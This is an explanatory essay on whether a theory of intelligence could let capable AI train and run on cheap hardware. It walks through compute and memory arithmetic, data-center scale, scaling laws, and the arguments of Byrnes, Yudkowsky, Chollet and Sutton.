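# Whether Algorithmic Insight Can Substitute for Scale in AI Hardware Requirements

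## What AI hardware does and what could make it cheaper

AI hardware is the chips, memory, networks, buildings and power lines used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are programs that consist mostly of adjustable numbers. They turn an input, such as a question, a photograph or a block of code, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Companies train and run the biggest ones in data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to *AI data centers*, an online collection from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI.

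Researchers disagree about how much of this hardware capable AI needs. Some think that a theory of intelligence, an account of how learning and reasoning work that is complete enough to build a capable system from, would let someone match today's systems with a few cheap chips. Others think that the amount of calculation itself produces the capability, or that good ideas help mainly when combined with a lot of calculation. To judge between these views, one has to know what the chips do and which part of that work is expensive.

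### Arithmetic and memory

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers. The chip stores them in memory and does arithmetic in separate circuits, so it has to fetch the parameters before it can use them. Two speeds therefore matter. Arithmetic speed is the number of FLOP the chip can do per second, written FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. People in the field use "compute" loosely for both the amount of calculation and the hardware that supplies it.

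A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Running a trained model is called inference. During inference, the chip uses the model's parameters to process the tokens so far, layer by layer, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Training uses the same pass and adds a second one. The model predicts the next token in existing text, and the training software measures how wrong the prediction was. The software then works backwards through the layers to find which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

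Two rules of thumb give the cost. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

- producing one token takes about 2 × N FLOP
- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it computes how the error depends on both the parameters and the numbers passed between layers. Training therefore takes about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

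Both rules ignore the extra arithmetic in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. For those models, N in the rules is only the number of parameters each token passes through, although memory still has to hold all of them.

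Training happens once, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. By these rules, inference has used as much compute as training once the model has produced three times as many tokens as it trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million users who each receive 5,000 tokens a day would produce that many in three months.

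### One model on one gaming card

A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, fills 16 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. It can run on a gaming GPU (graphics processing unit), a type of chip that companies first sold for drawing video-game images. A good gaming GPU has a memory bandwidth of about 1,000 GB/s and an arithmetic speed of about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

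The chip has to read all the weights once to produce a token. At 1,000 GB/s it can read the 16 GB of weights about 62 times a second, so one user gets at most 62 tokens a second. Each token takes 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and the chip can do enough arithmetic for about 5,000 tokens a second. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits therefore sit idle about 99% of the time, waiting for data, and doubling their number would not speed up token generation.

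An operator with many users can get around this by reading the weights once and using them for everybody's next token. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at roughly 80 simultaneous users, ignoring the memory that each user's own text takes up. This sharing is a large part of why big data centers can produce tokens cheaply. A person running the model at home has no other users, but can store each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits the model shrinks to 4 GB and the ceiling rises to 250 tokens a second, though the quality of the output may suffer.

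Training the same model takes far more computation. If the developer uses 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the gaming GPU about 275 years at full speed. Training also wouldn't fit in the GPU's memory. The usual method keeps several extra numbers for each parameter, around 16 bytes in all, so the 8 billion parameters need about 128 GB. Memory bandwidth is less of a problem in training, because the chip processes many thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. Training mainly requires fast arithmetic and, when many chips work on one model, a fast network to keep their copies of the parameters synchronized.

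### General-purpose and specialised chips

A GPU is general-purpose in that programmers can make it run many different algorithms, including ones invented after it was designed. This flexibility requires circuitry to fetch and decode instructions, schedule work, and support number formats and operations that a given model may never use. A specialised chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), leaves out some of this circuitry and uses the space for one algorithm or a narrow family of them.

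Chips vary in how specialised they are. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are more specialised than a GPU because they are built around the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, but they can still run many different models. The most specialised chip would have one model's weights fixed in its circuits. It would not need to fetch them from a separate memory, which would remove the bottleneck in the gaming-card example, but it could run only that model. The more specialised a chip is, the fewer customers there are to share the one-off cost of designing it and preparing to manufacture it.

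Big buyers use different chips. Epoch AI reports that Google fills its data centers with TPUs and Amazon uses Trainium, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI rely mainly on Nvidia GPUs.

### The largest clusters

Because these chips differ so much, Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, after a data-center GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI estimates the largest sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In late November 2026 the top five by computing capacity were these:

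| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the power. These numbers are approximate. Epoch AI expects the power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

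They also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it projected in June 2026 that Meta's Hyperion site would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The record for power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, so part of the growth in computing capacity comes from newer chips that do more calculation per watt, and the rest from building more.

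Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the capital cost of that site at $35.8 billion in August, when it had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and drew 946 MW. It projected $58 billion for early 2027, at 1,531 MW. At the August cost per megawatt, the November size would cost about $47 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) independently estimates a similar cost per megawatt, at about $41 billion for a typical 1,000 MW campus. For a 200 MW training campus, he attributes about two-thirds of the cost to computing equipment and the rest to real estate and power infrastructure.

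A 1,000 MW site costs about $8.5 billion a year over the life of its equipment, according to a model by Epoch AI. The annual cost is about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. The model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% average use, 14% overhead) imply an electricity bill of around $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the $8.5 billion. A chip that used less energy but cost the same to buy would therefore reduce the owner's costs only slightly, though it might let the owner fit more computing into a site with a limited power supply.

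For comparison with the gaming card, Colossus 2 could do about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second on 8-bit numbers in August. At that theoretical speed, it would train the 8-billion-parameter model in under six minutes, but no real training run gets near that speed, and such a small model could not keep so many chips busy. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool company Cursor all use Colossus 2 for both training and inference, so its size is a poor guide to the size of any single training run.

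### Scaling laws

Companies build on this scale largely because of a regularity. When developers increase a model's parameters and training data, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve, and they can fit a formula to that curve from smaller runs and use it to predict larger ones. Such a formula is a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and N and D are parameters and training tokens as before. E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, since some of what comes next in a text is simply unpredictable. Researchers find A, B and the exponents α and β by fitting the formula to actual training runs.

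The exponents determine how quickly error falls with scale. If α is 0.3, ten times as many parameters cut the second term in half. If β is also 0.3 and the developer splits extra compute sensibly between parameters and data, the error above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Ten times the compute then removes only 29% of this excess error, and halving it takes about 100 times the compute. These exponents are round numbers for illustration, but published fits for language models also give exponents well below 1.

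A better algorithm could lower A and B in the same formula, or it could raise the exponents. With the exponents above, cutting both A and B by 10% is equivalent to doubling compute, both for a student with one GPU and for a company with a million. (The factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for a given result is its compute-equivalent gain.) If the overall exponent rose from 0.15 to 0.2, halving the excess error would take 32 times the compute instead of 100, and the advantage over the old method would keep growing with scale. Raising the exponents would reduce the compute needed for a fixed goal, but it would most benefit whoever has the most hardware.

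A scaling law is a curve fitted to results from one family of methods over the range tested. It predicts error on text, which is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. It doesn't rule out a method with much better constants, but it is not evidence that one exists.

### Training, running and the kind of chip

"Could AI run on cheap hardware?" combines three questions: whether a capable system could take less compute to train, whether it could take less compute to run, and whether a cheaper kind of chip could do the same work. People often argue about these as if they were one question, but the answers can differ.

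Under the 6 × N × D rule, training an 80-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion. The smaller model needs a tenth of the compute to generate each token, and it fits on a gaming card. How well the two would perform depends on the constants in the scaling law. But a developer can clearly use a long, expensive training run to produce a model that needs little compute to run, so a capable model on a laptop is no evidence that a laptop, or anything like one, could have trained it.

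A model can also take relatively little compute to train but a lot of memory to run. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares the final training runs of two large models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million, roughly eleven times as many, on more powerful GPUs. Josephson credits algorithmic improvements for the difference, including a mixture-of-experts design. But DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 GB even at one byte each. That is about forty times what the 8-billion-parameter model needs and far too much for a home computer.

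Some improvements help only with running a model, not with training it. As a language model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far in memory and rereads it for every new token. Multi-query attention, a technique from 2019, makes that record smaller. Josephson puts the technique's compute-equivalent gain in training at 1×, meaning no gain. It seemed to matter little at first because researchers had tested it on small models that were not short of memory, but it became important once models grew.

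A cheaper kind of chip lowers the price of each operation, or the cost of moving the data, without changing the number of operations. In principle these savings multiply with the algorithmic ones, so a method that needs a tenth of the compute would cost a hundredth as much on a chip that does each operation for a tenth of the price. But the chip must be able to run the new method. A theory of intelligence good enough to replace today's algorithms might also replace the matrix arithmetic that today's specialised chips do well, and its first users would then have to use general-purpose hardware until somebody designed a chip for it.

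## The case that a theory of intelligence would make cheap hardware enough

People who expect cheap hardware to be enough usually expect someone to discover a different kind of algorithm, rather than expecting today's language models to shrink until they fit on it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, gives a detailed version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. Once somebody finds it, he expects something like one consumer gaming GPU to be enough for AI that matches a person's abilities and speed, "not just for inference, but even for training from scratch."

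### The argument from the brain

Byrnes starts from the fact that groups of people can found companies and grow them to $1 billion a year in revenue without anyone from outside the species assigning the tasks. In his view, AI can't do this. Since people can, some algorithm must be capable of it, and human brains run that algorithm.

He locates most of it in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. On this account, people learn vision, language and planning with the same machinery, rather than having separate built-in machinery for each.

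Some neuroscientists would dispute that, so Byrnes has a fallback argument. Whatever the brain's algorithm is, its design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up about 750 MB, a twentieth of the memory an 8-billion-parameter model needs. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and that part has no room for a long list of skills, so it must mostly specify a way of learning them.

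Byrnes also argues that this way of learning is general. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and since then humans have used one brain design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. A person operating an unfamiliar robot gets much better at it within hours, without anyone having to run a research project first. Byrnes expects a future AI design to pick up new work the same way.

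Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of what the six layers of the cortex do. The theories contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toy models. If one of the theories were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into software that did everything the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that a very different learning algorithm remains to be discovered.

If the brain works by computation, it is hard to dispute that a compact learning algorithm for general intelligence exists. But language models are compact in the same sense. A short program can specify a model's nearly identical layers, their random starting values, and the training procedure, yet that program may still need months on a giant cluster before it produces anything useful.

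The genome is also the product of a long search. Byrnes describes, and mostly rejects, the view that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, a bit like a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes of experience. If that view is right, programmers would have to reproduce the results of the search as well as the general idea. Byrnes thinks the brain has some tuning of this kind, but that a small team could work it out by trial and error.

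Rockets also took more than one brain to invent. *Homo sapiens* existed for something like 300,000 years, mostly without farming, and the later inventions took billions of people who learned from one another. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related point in a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Ngo thought that a sharp change in culture caused part of the human leap in ability, and that AI training wouldn't include such a change. Byrnes can answer that culture came out of brains. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to imitate, created a sign language with its own grammar. That is decent evidence that brains do more than copy, though creating the language took a community of children.

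### Why a simple core might be a cheap one

Most of Byrnes's case that cheap hardware would be enough comes from an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). His argument depends on the difference between copying a mechanism and understanding it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both give the right answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude.

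His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that generally ran at 3 MHz. A programmer who tried to reproduce its behavior perfectly struggled to make his software run fast enough on a 3,000 MHz computer, which had about a thousand times the console's clock speed. Other programmers, who settled for making the games work, managed it in the 1990s on 25 MHz machines, with about eight times the console's clock speed.

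Byrnes thinks neurons are like the transistors in these examples. An engineer who knew what the neurons were for could skip most of the biological detail and write the algorithm directly for a silicon chip. He lowers his estimate of the hardware needed by a factor of about 100 for this, and acknowledges that he isn't justifying the number. The factor could be much smaller if the biological detail turns out to be useful.

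In 2023 he put 75% on a single high-end gaming PC, with an Nvidia RTX 4090, being enough to run human-level AI at human speed once researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He set the bar at the ability to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. For a gaming PC on sale in 2033, and with as little as a fifth of human speed, he put it at 85%. (His figures rest on estimates of how much computation a brain does, which people dispute.)

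The 2025 post extends the claim to training, with a guess that the new kind of AI will need a thousandth of the training compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, its training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹. A gaming GPU running at full speed would take about a year to do that much computation, compared with 275 years for the 8-billion-parameter language model, and 25 such GPUs would take two weeks.

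As evidence that an algorithm can be this much better, Byrnes points to a 2020 comparison of two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and the transformers that underlie current language models. Their performance followed different curves as compute grew, which shows that the curve depends on the algorithm. The comparison doesn't show that a curve a thousand times better exists, and for that Byrnes relies almost entirely on the brain.

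Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of Byrnes's overall picture, as saying in 2018 that a chess program with much less than an insect's brain can beat people. Human brains turn out to be badly suited to chess, though people used to think of it as a test of intelligence. Christiano thought brains were probably better suited to science, though it wasn't clear how much better, and that something as smart as a crow but designed for science might conceivably outdo people. If so, even hardware equivalent to a human brain could be more than necessary. But most of science lacks the few fixed rules and clear winner that chess has.

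### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes also guesses that the new algorithm would need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first clearly impressive results to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes expects it to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

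His reason is that the new AI would learn mainly by working things out for itself rather than by imitation. Language models get good quickly because they copy human text, but he thinks they then cannot go beyond what people already know. The new kind of algorithm would look useless for a long time. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes little more. A brain-like system could also have more neurons than a person, run faster, and merge what its copies had learned.

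One objection is that developers would use extra size and speed to make up for the system's weaknesses before it reached human level, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the system do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He adds that once researchers understood the main idea, they could turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers for explanations of the brain's remaining tricks.

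These are guesses about a system nobody has built. Language models have improved through a long series of better methods, which suggests that a new algorithm might need one too. Byrnes replied to this in a July 2026 addition to his post, which refers to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the usual account of that series is somewhat misleading, and that the gains that did occur came from features brain-like AI would not share, especially the reliance on huge amounts of data and compute.

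### A 286 and a home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky has gone much further than Byrnes, who quotes him telling Ngo that a superintelligence could probably get human-level, human-speed intelligence to run "on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto "a home computer from 1995", though he didn't know whether getting fairly close would take a hundred years or a thousand. These remarks are about the limits of what is possible and don't suggest that anyone will build such a thing soon.

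One objection to the 286 claim is that the chip is too slow to process video, but this assumes that a program must examine every pixel. Video at a modest 320 × 240 pixels and 30 frames a second contains 2.3 million pixels a second. A 12.5 MHz 286 has about five clock cycles per pixel, and a single multiplication takes more than ten. Human vision is sharp only in a small patch at the center, and a program could work similarly by sampling one pixel in 16 and following whatever matters in a small window. It would then have almost 90 cycles for each pixel it examined. Even a system too slow for tasks like catching a ball might still be able to reason.

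Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address 16 MB, and Byrnes suspects that this can't hold enough knowledge of the world to do what people do. He puts a rough ceiling of 100 billion bits, or 12.5 GB, on what a brain has learned. A program can sometimes recompute a fact instead of storing it, but the 286 is probably too slow for that to help much. The 1995 home computer has the same problem, since it typically came with 8 or 16 MB. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* applies the same kind of test to the Commodore 64, which has 64 KiB of memory. A vocabulary of 20,000 words wouldn't fit without compression, and neither would the start and end states of a simulation of 1,000 particles, at 72 bytes per particle. A gaming GPU with 24 GB passes these tests easily, which is one reason Byrnes prefers to argue about that hardware.

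Yudkowsky has given little argument for his numbers. He told Ngo that he had specific ideas for reaching AGI by something other than "Stack More Layers", but that publishing them would harm the world if they were right. He also thinks that comparisons with the brain are a poor guide to computing needs. He points to energy, where people know enough about how brains and chips use power to see that the two figures are almost unrelated. He expects that anyone who understood intelligence would say the same about computation. If he is right, comparisons with the brain also can't be used as evidence that AGI will need little computation. Jacob Cannell disagrees. In the discussion of *contra yudkowsky on ai doom*, he says he predicted that AGI would need massive, brain-like amounts of training compute.

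In another part of the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that the idea explaining why the brain works is much smaller than the brain. But he also conceded that he had expected AI to become powerful by improving itself, and had missed that capabilities could grow "in a more boring way", by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress".

### Four objections and the record to December 2026

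Byrnes considers four objections to the idea of a much more powerful kind of AI, one of which is that somebody would have found it by now. He admits that lucrative breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare, but offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These aren't very convincing, since no industry was spending billions of dollars to find them. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, is a better example. It confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

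He also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. This 1859 conjecture about prime numbers has a $1 million prize attached and was still open in 2025, so large rewards evidently don't guarantee a quick solution. He wrote "Maybe! But not necessarily" about whether it would have been solved if companies had spent as much on it as they were spending on AI, and added that the proof might turn out to be elegant.

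On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the next day he had checked all 175,187 files with two independent programs and found no errors. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and it also passed his checks.

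Byrnes's general point survives, since the problem stayed open for 167 years even though a solution existed all along. But the companies that spent the billions did get a proof, from the kind of AI that he considers a dead end. The order of events is also suggestive. A system running on a lot of hardware found a gigantic proof, and within five days there was another less than a hundredth as long. If intelligence went the same way, large and expensive systems would come first, and people or AIs would then find the small version by studying them. This is only an analogy, though, and at 76,000 lines even the shorter proof is not elegant.

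The second objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before anything else is ready. Byrnes disagrees, because he thinks they will never manage ambitious projects like building that billion-dollar company on their own, "not soon, not ever", though he allows that he could be wrong. No AI had done it as of December 2026, but that is weak evidence for his view. Even very successful founders usually need years to reach such revenue, so a system that became capable of it in 2026 would not have had time to show it.

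The proof does undermine his reason for expecting failure. If imitation stops at existing human knowledge, a language model shouldn't have been able to contribute so much to a proof that no human knew. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Mathematics may be a special case. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought it needed shallower thinking than science does, so a proof like this is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than it might seem. He did find it hard to imagine AI doing good science within five years by having "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", though he wouldn't rule it out. After the proof, he said in a comment Mowshowitz also quotes that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything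 you can definitely test", including AI research. A computer can check a proof in hours, for example, but it can't check a business plan.

Another objection is that a new kind of AI would be just another kind of machine learning. Byrnes replies that learning algorithms can differ a great deal, and that this one would change both how capable an AI can be with a given amount of compute and how hard it is to make safe. This reply mostly restates his view, and it depends on the brain argument being right.

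The last objection is that language models will discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only in the way that search engines and programming libraries help. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but it's much harder to defend now that a model has done a large part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. He also says it wouldn't matter to him if they did, because he cares about what happens after the discovery. It matters quite a lot for hardware, because if finding the principle takes data centers full of language models, somebody has to pay for those data centers before insight can replace scale.

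### Defining intelligence and making it cheap

Suppose a researcher did write down exactly what intelligence is. Would cheap AI follow? There is already one precise theory to test this on. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the ideal agent. AIXI receives observations and rewards from a world it knows nothing about, and treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how that world works. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen, and rates each plan π by

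V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

Here q runs over the remaining programs, ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward plan π would earn up to a chosen horizon if q were the true world. A program that is one bit longer counts half as much, so simple explanations dominate. A plan can include responses to things the agent hasn't seen yet. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and starts again.

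By AIXI's own definition, no agent does better on average, but no computer can run AIXI because the sum covers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. The definition also has a weakness, which is that program length depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave terribly.

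Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It considers only decision-making programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. It first searches through proofs to find programs that never overestimate their future reward. Then, before each action, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. There can be about 2^l of them, so each action takes time of order t · 2^l.

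If l = 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and each program runs for just one step, AIXItl already needs 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps to choose one action. Colossus 2, at its theoretical August speed, would take 18 years to run them. AIXItl is a complete theory of intelligence in the sense that a programmer could implement it, but it is useless for saving hardware. To reduce AI's hardware requirements, a theory has to provide a way to avoid nearly all of that search.

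François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, defined intelligence in terms of efficiency in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a bad measure, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. What counts for him is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, his formula averages, over many tasks,

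difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two programs reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million, the first is more intelligent, provided it didn't start out knowing more.

This sounds close to what Byrnes wants, except that the formula includes data and leaves out computation. Chollet mentioned that one could add efficiency in computing, energy and time. AIXI's method of prediction needs very little data but an infinite amount of computation. If a program of K bits generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones, the method's total expected squared error over the whole sequence is at most about 0.35 × K. So a theory that explained how people learn from so few examples might reduce the data AI needs without letting it run on a cheaper chip.

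### Groups looking for a new principle

Several organizations are looking for an alternative to ever-larger language models. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, comes closest to the search that Byrnes describes. Hawkins thinks that each of the cortex's repeating units learns its own models of objects by moving and sensing, and that the units then vote on what is there. In 2025 the project reported that its open-source system, Monty, had learned 77 household objects with far less computation than a conventional neural network used for comparison, and could recognize the objects and their orientation in simulation. Monty runs on ordinary processors. Recognizing objects is still far from being able to run a company, and the experiments do not show whether the approach extends to language or abstract reasoning.

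John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, guessed in 2022 that the code for AGI would come to tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. Three years later his company, Keen Technologies, showed a robot that learned to play a real Atari console by watching the screen through a camera and moving the joystick. A gaming laptop did the computation. Playing on a real console is much harder than playing inside a simulator, because the game doesn't wait while the program computes its next move. But Atari games are a narrow test, and programs had been learning them in simulation for over a decade.

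Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, started Ndea in January 2025. They want AI to learn by writing short programs that explain a handful of examples, with neural networks suggesting which programs to try. This directly addresses the problem with AIXItl, because good suggestions would let the computer skip almost all of the 2^l candidates. At launch they announced the method but no working system, so there was no hardware requirement to compare.

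Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has much more money to pursue his alternative. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun wants AI to learn how the world behaves by predicting a simplified summary of what will happen next, instead of every word or pixel. Most of the evidence for this approach predates the company. In 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters that learned from over a million hours of video. After another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in labs it had never seen. Meta trained it on data-center GPUs, so it also used a good deal of scale. LeCun also co-authored *LeWorldModel* (2026), which applies the idea to a model with only 15 million parameters that trains on one GPU in a few hours. Its tasks were simple simulations, such as pushing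 a block into position.

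## The case for scale, and the view that insight and scale work together

The case for scale draws on the history of AI, in which people with clever ideas have often lost to people with bigger computers. Richard Sutton made this case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that researchers still argue about. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn by trial and error from rewards. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit large amounts of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin."

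### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In chess, most researchers wanted programs to use what people understand about the game. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. Sutton mentions that it had special hardware, and IBM had in fact designed a chip just for chess and installed 480 of them. The win is therefore evidence for specialised chips as well as for scale.

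The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later. Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by programming in human knowledge of the game, and all of it proved irrelevant once others applied search at scale and let programs learn by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple geometric shapes, but neural networks that learn their own features now do much better.

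Sutton finds that each time, built-in knowledge helps at first and researchers enjoy adding it, but progress levels off. Then somebody gets further with a simpler method and more compute. He thinks researchers repeat this mistake because they plan as if their computing power were fixed, even though they will have far more of it in slightly more time than a typical project takes. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving as compute grows. He argues that developers should build systems that can discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

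New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reprints part of an essay by Samuel Albanie, who spent months designing special network structures for computer vision before a simple system with far more training compute beat them in early 2021. Albanie traces the case for scale back to Hans Moravec, who argued in 1976 that slow computers were a major reason for AI's disappointing progress. In 1998 Moravec estimated that human-level thinking takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and predicted that affordable machines would reach that speed by the 2020s. A good gaming GPU now does about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure. Nobody has human-level AI running on one, so either his estimate was too low or, as Byrnes thinks, the right algorithm is missing.

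In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues against programming in knowledge of chess or grammar, which Byrnes isn't proposing to do. If the brain's learning algorithm is as general as Byrnes thinks, it is the kind of method Sutton recommends. Sutton doesn't claim that today's general methods use compute well, so his essay doesn't settle whether algorithmic insight can substitute for scale.

In 2009 a chess program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires while running on a mobile phone. Its performance rating of 2,898 was higher than any human player's rating at the time, and it searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. So chess programs first reached the level of the best human players through scale, and within twelve years better programming made that level possible on a phone. However, a chess program needs very little knowledge of the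 world.

### Sutton's criticism of language models

People often cite the essay as a reason to build bigger language models, but Sutton doesn't think they are the right way to use more compute. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that language models were the one scalable way anyone had found to turn huge amounts of compute into knowledge of the world. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also put in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

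Sutton's main complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He thinks it has no real goal, so it can't tell a good action from a bad one, and it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it by reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added the scalable method later, but in practice they got locked into the human knowledge and lost to people who hadn't.

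This is the weakest part of Sutton's argument. By 2025 developers were already training language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which gives the models a goal and a reward of the kind he asks for. Jin (2026) reports in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* that in a July 2026 speech Sutton pointed to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, as evidence that learning from experience works. But AlphaProof began as a language model trained on existing text and then learned from experience, the combination Patel had suggested.

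Some evidence also suggests that language models can now improve with practice. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three models (Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2) were the first to get substantially better over ten plays of a board game. Learning a job requires far more than improving over ten plays of one game. Sutton told Patel that the models' success in mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the world, because the consequences of a mathematical step follow from the rules and don't have to be observed.

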